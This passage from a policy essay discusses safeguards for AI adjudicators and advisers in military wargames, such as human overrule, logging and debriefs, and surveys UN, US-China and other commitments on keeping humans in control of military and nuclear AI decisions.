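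Human umpires should be able to overrule the AI. The US Naval War College's handbook uses the term "semi-rigid" for games in which rules produce a result and the lead adjudicator may change it. At the Army's staff college, officers corrected an AI umpire that had underestimated enemy missile salvos. This is good evidence that review catches errors, but not that the corrected rulings were right. In Millennium Challenge, people overruled the results to refloat Blue's fleet. The log should therefore include every change, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it.

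Proper review takes more time than those officers had, but not prohibitively more. Reading nine 1,000-word rulings in full would have added about 25 minutes to their session of just under three hours, and arguing about them would have added more. The Army War College turned to language models partly because strict rules and slow adjudication had produced mixed results, and War Room warns that the work of running a game can overwhelm what students learn from it.

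After the last turn, the debrief should ask which ideas came from the AI. Otherwise, an analyst may credit the players with a plan they copied, and a sponsor may mistake it for independent expert judgement. Epstein cites a study by Wallace and colleagues (2025), in which 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that debriefing is important but did not consider high fidelity essential, which suggests that designers can give up some realism. Nobody appears to have tested the question proposed here. Players may forget where an idea came from or be embarrassed to say, so they should answer in writing and the analyst should check their answers against the AI's log. Writing and checking the answers takes perhaps 15 minutes.

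Designers can also let players see the AI fail in practice, although players may then learn to ignore it. All of these measures are voluntary, and the official commitments on military AI mostly concern a different problem.

### Rules about who decides

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the dangers of using AI in the systems states use to command their nuclear weapons. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of those systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI in them will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state opposed the text or abstained.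 The resolution doesn't bind states.

The resolution's preamble comes closer to the problem of advice. It expresses concern about shorter response times and "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which could describe a cabinet given a slanted list of options. It also mentions automation bias, but as something that affects training data and algorithm design, not as a habit of the person reading the output. The demands that follow set no standard for advice, and the resolution never mentions wargames.

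Of the commitments the Assembly quotes, the one by France and Britain has the broadest wording. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" could cover an AI adviser. But an officer reading a model's forecast aloud to the prime minister would arguably count as human involvement, so the promise may rule out very little. Both countries voted against the resolution.

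The United States and China have made narrower promises. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In September 2026, Xi called at the White House for AI to remain "always under human control", but President Trump had ruled out negotiating limits that morning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The summit did produce a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If the channel works, a government could use it to explain that a software fault caused a collision. No model in Payne's tournament ever sent its rival such an explanation.

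Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military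 AI*.

Bessent's wording is about decisions that an AI makes, so a cabinet that chooses from an AI's list meets the condition because a human made the decision, even if nobody considered other options. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Liao also said that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI's mistake could start or prolong a war. Experimental wargames could supply some of these scenarios.

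Other international talks have the same gap. Negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a weak pledge to keep talking for up to two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Those talks cover weapons rather than AI advisers. On December 4, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of weapons and warned about AI in early-warning systems, whose output informs leaders. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

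A wider UN discussion of military AI, which began in 2024, comes closest to the subject. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists decision-support systems among the uses covered on its page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. States held a first informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). However, the United States considers the UN the wrong place for this discussion, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The next summit on responsible military AI, which is separate from the UN process, is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

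Domestic US policy mostly encourages the military to use AI. Nuclear command and control was still off-limits to the US military's AI experiments in January 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025). A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo urging that AI be "widely integrated across the military", as quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *AI's inclination to 'go nuclear'*. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and protect human skills as the military adopts AI, Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). Protecting skills would at least address the risk that officers lose the ability to judge AI's advice. Congress had passed neither bill by late November, and both lapse in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

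NATO's definition of a wargame has the same limitation as these promises, since it requires people to make the decisions but doesn't cover where their options come from. A ministry that pays for a game can address this without a treaty by writing the safeguards into the contract and asking for the AI's logs along with the final report.
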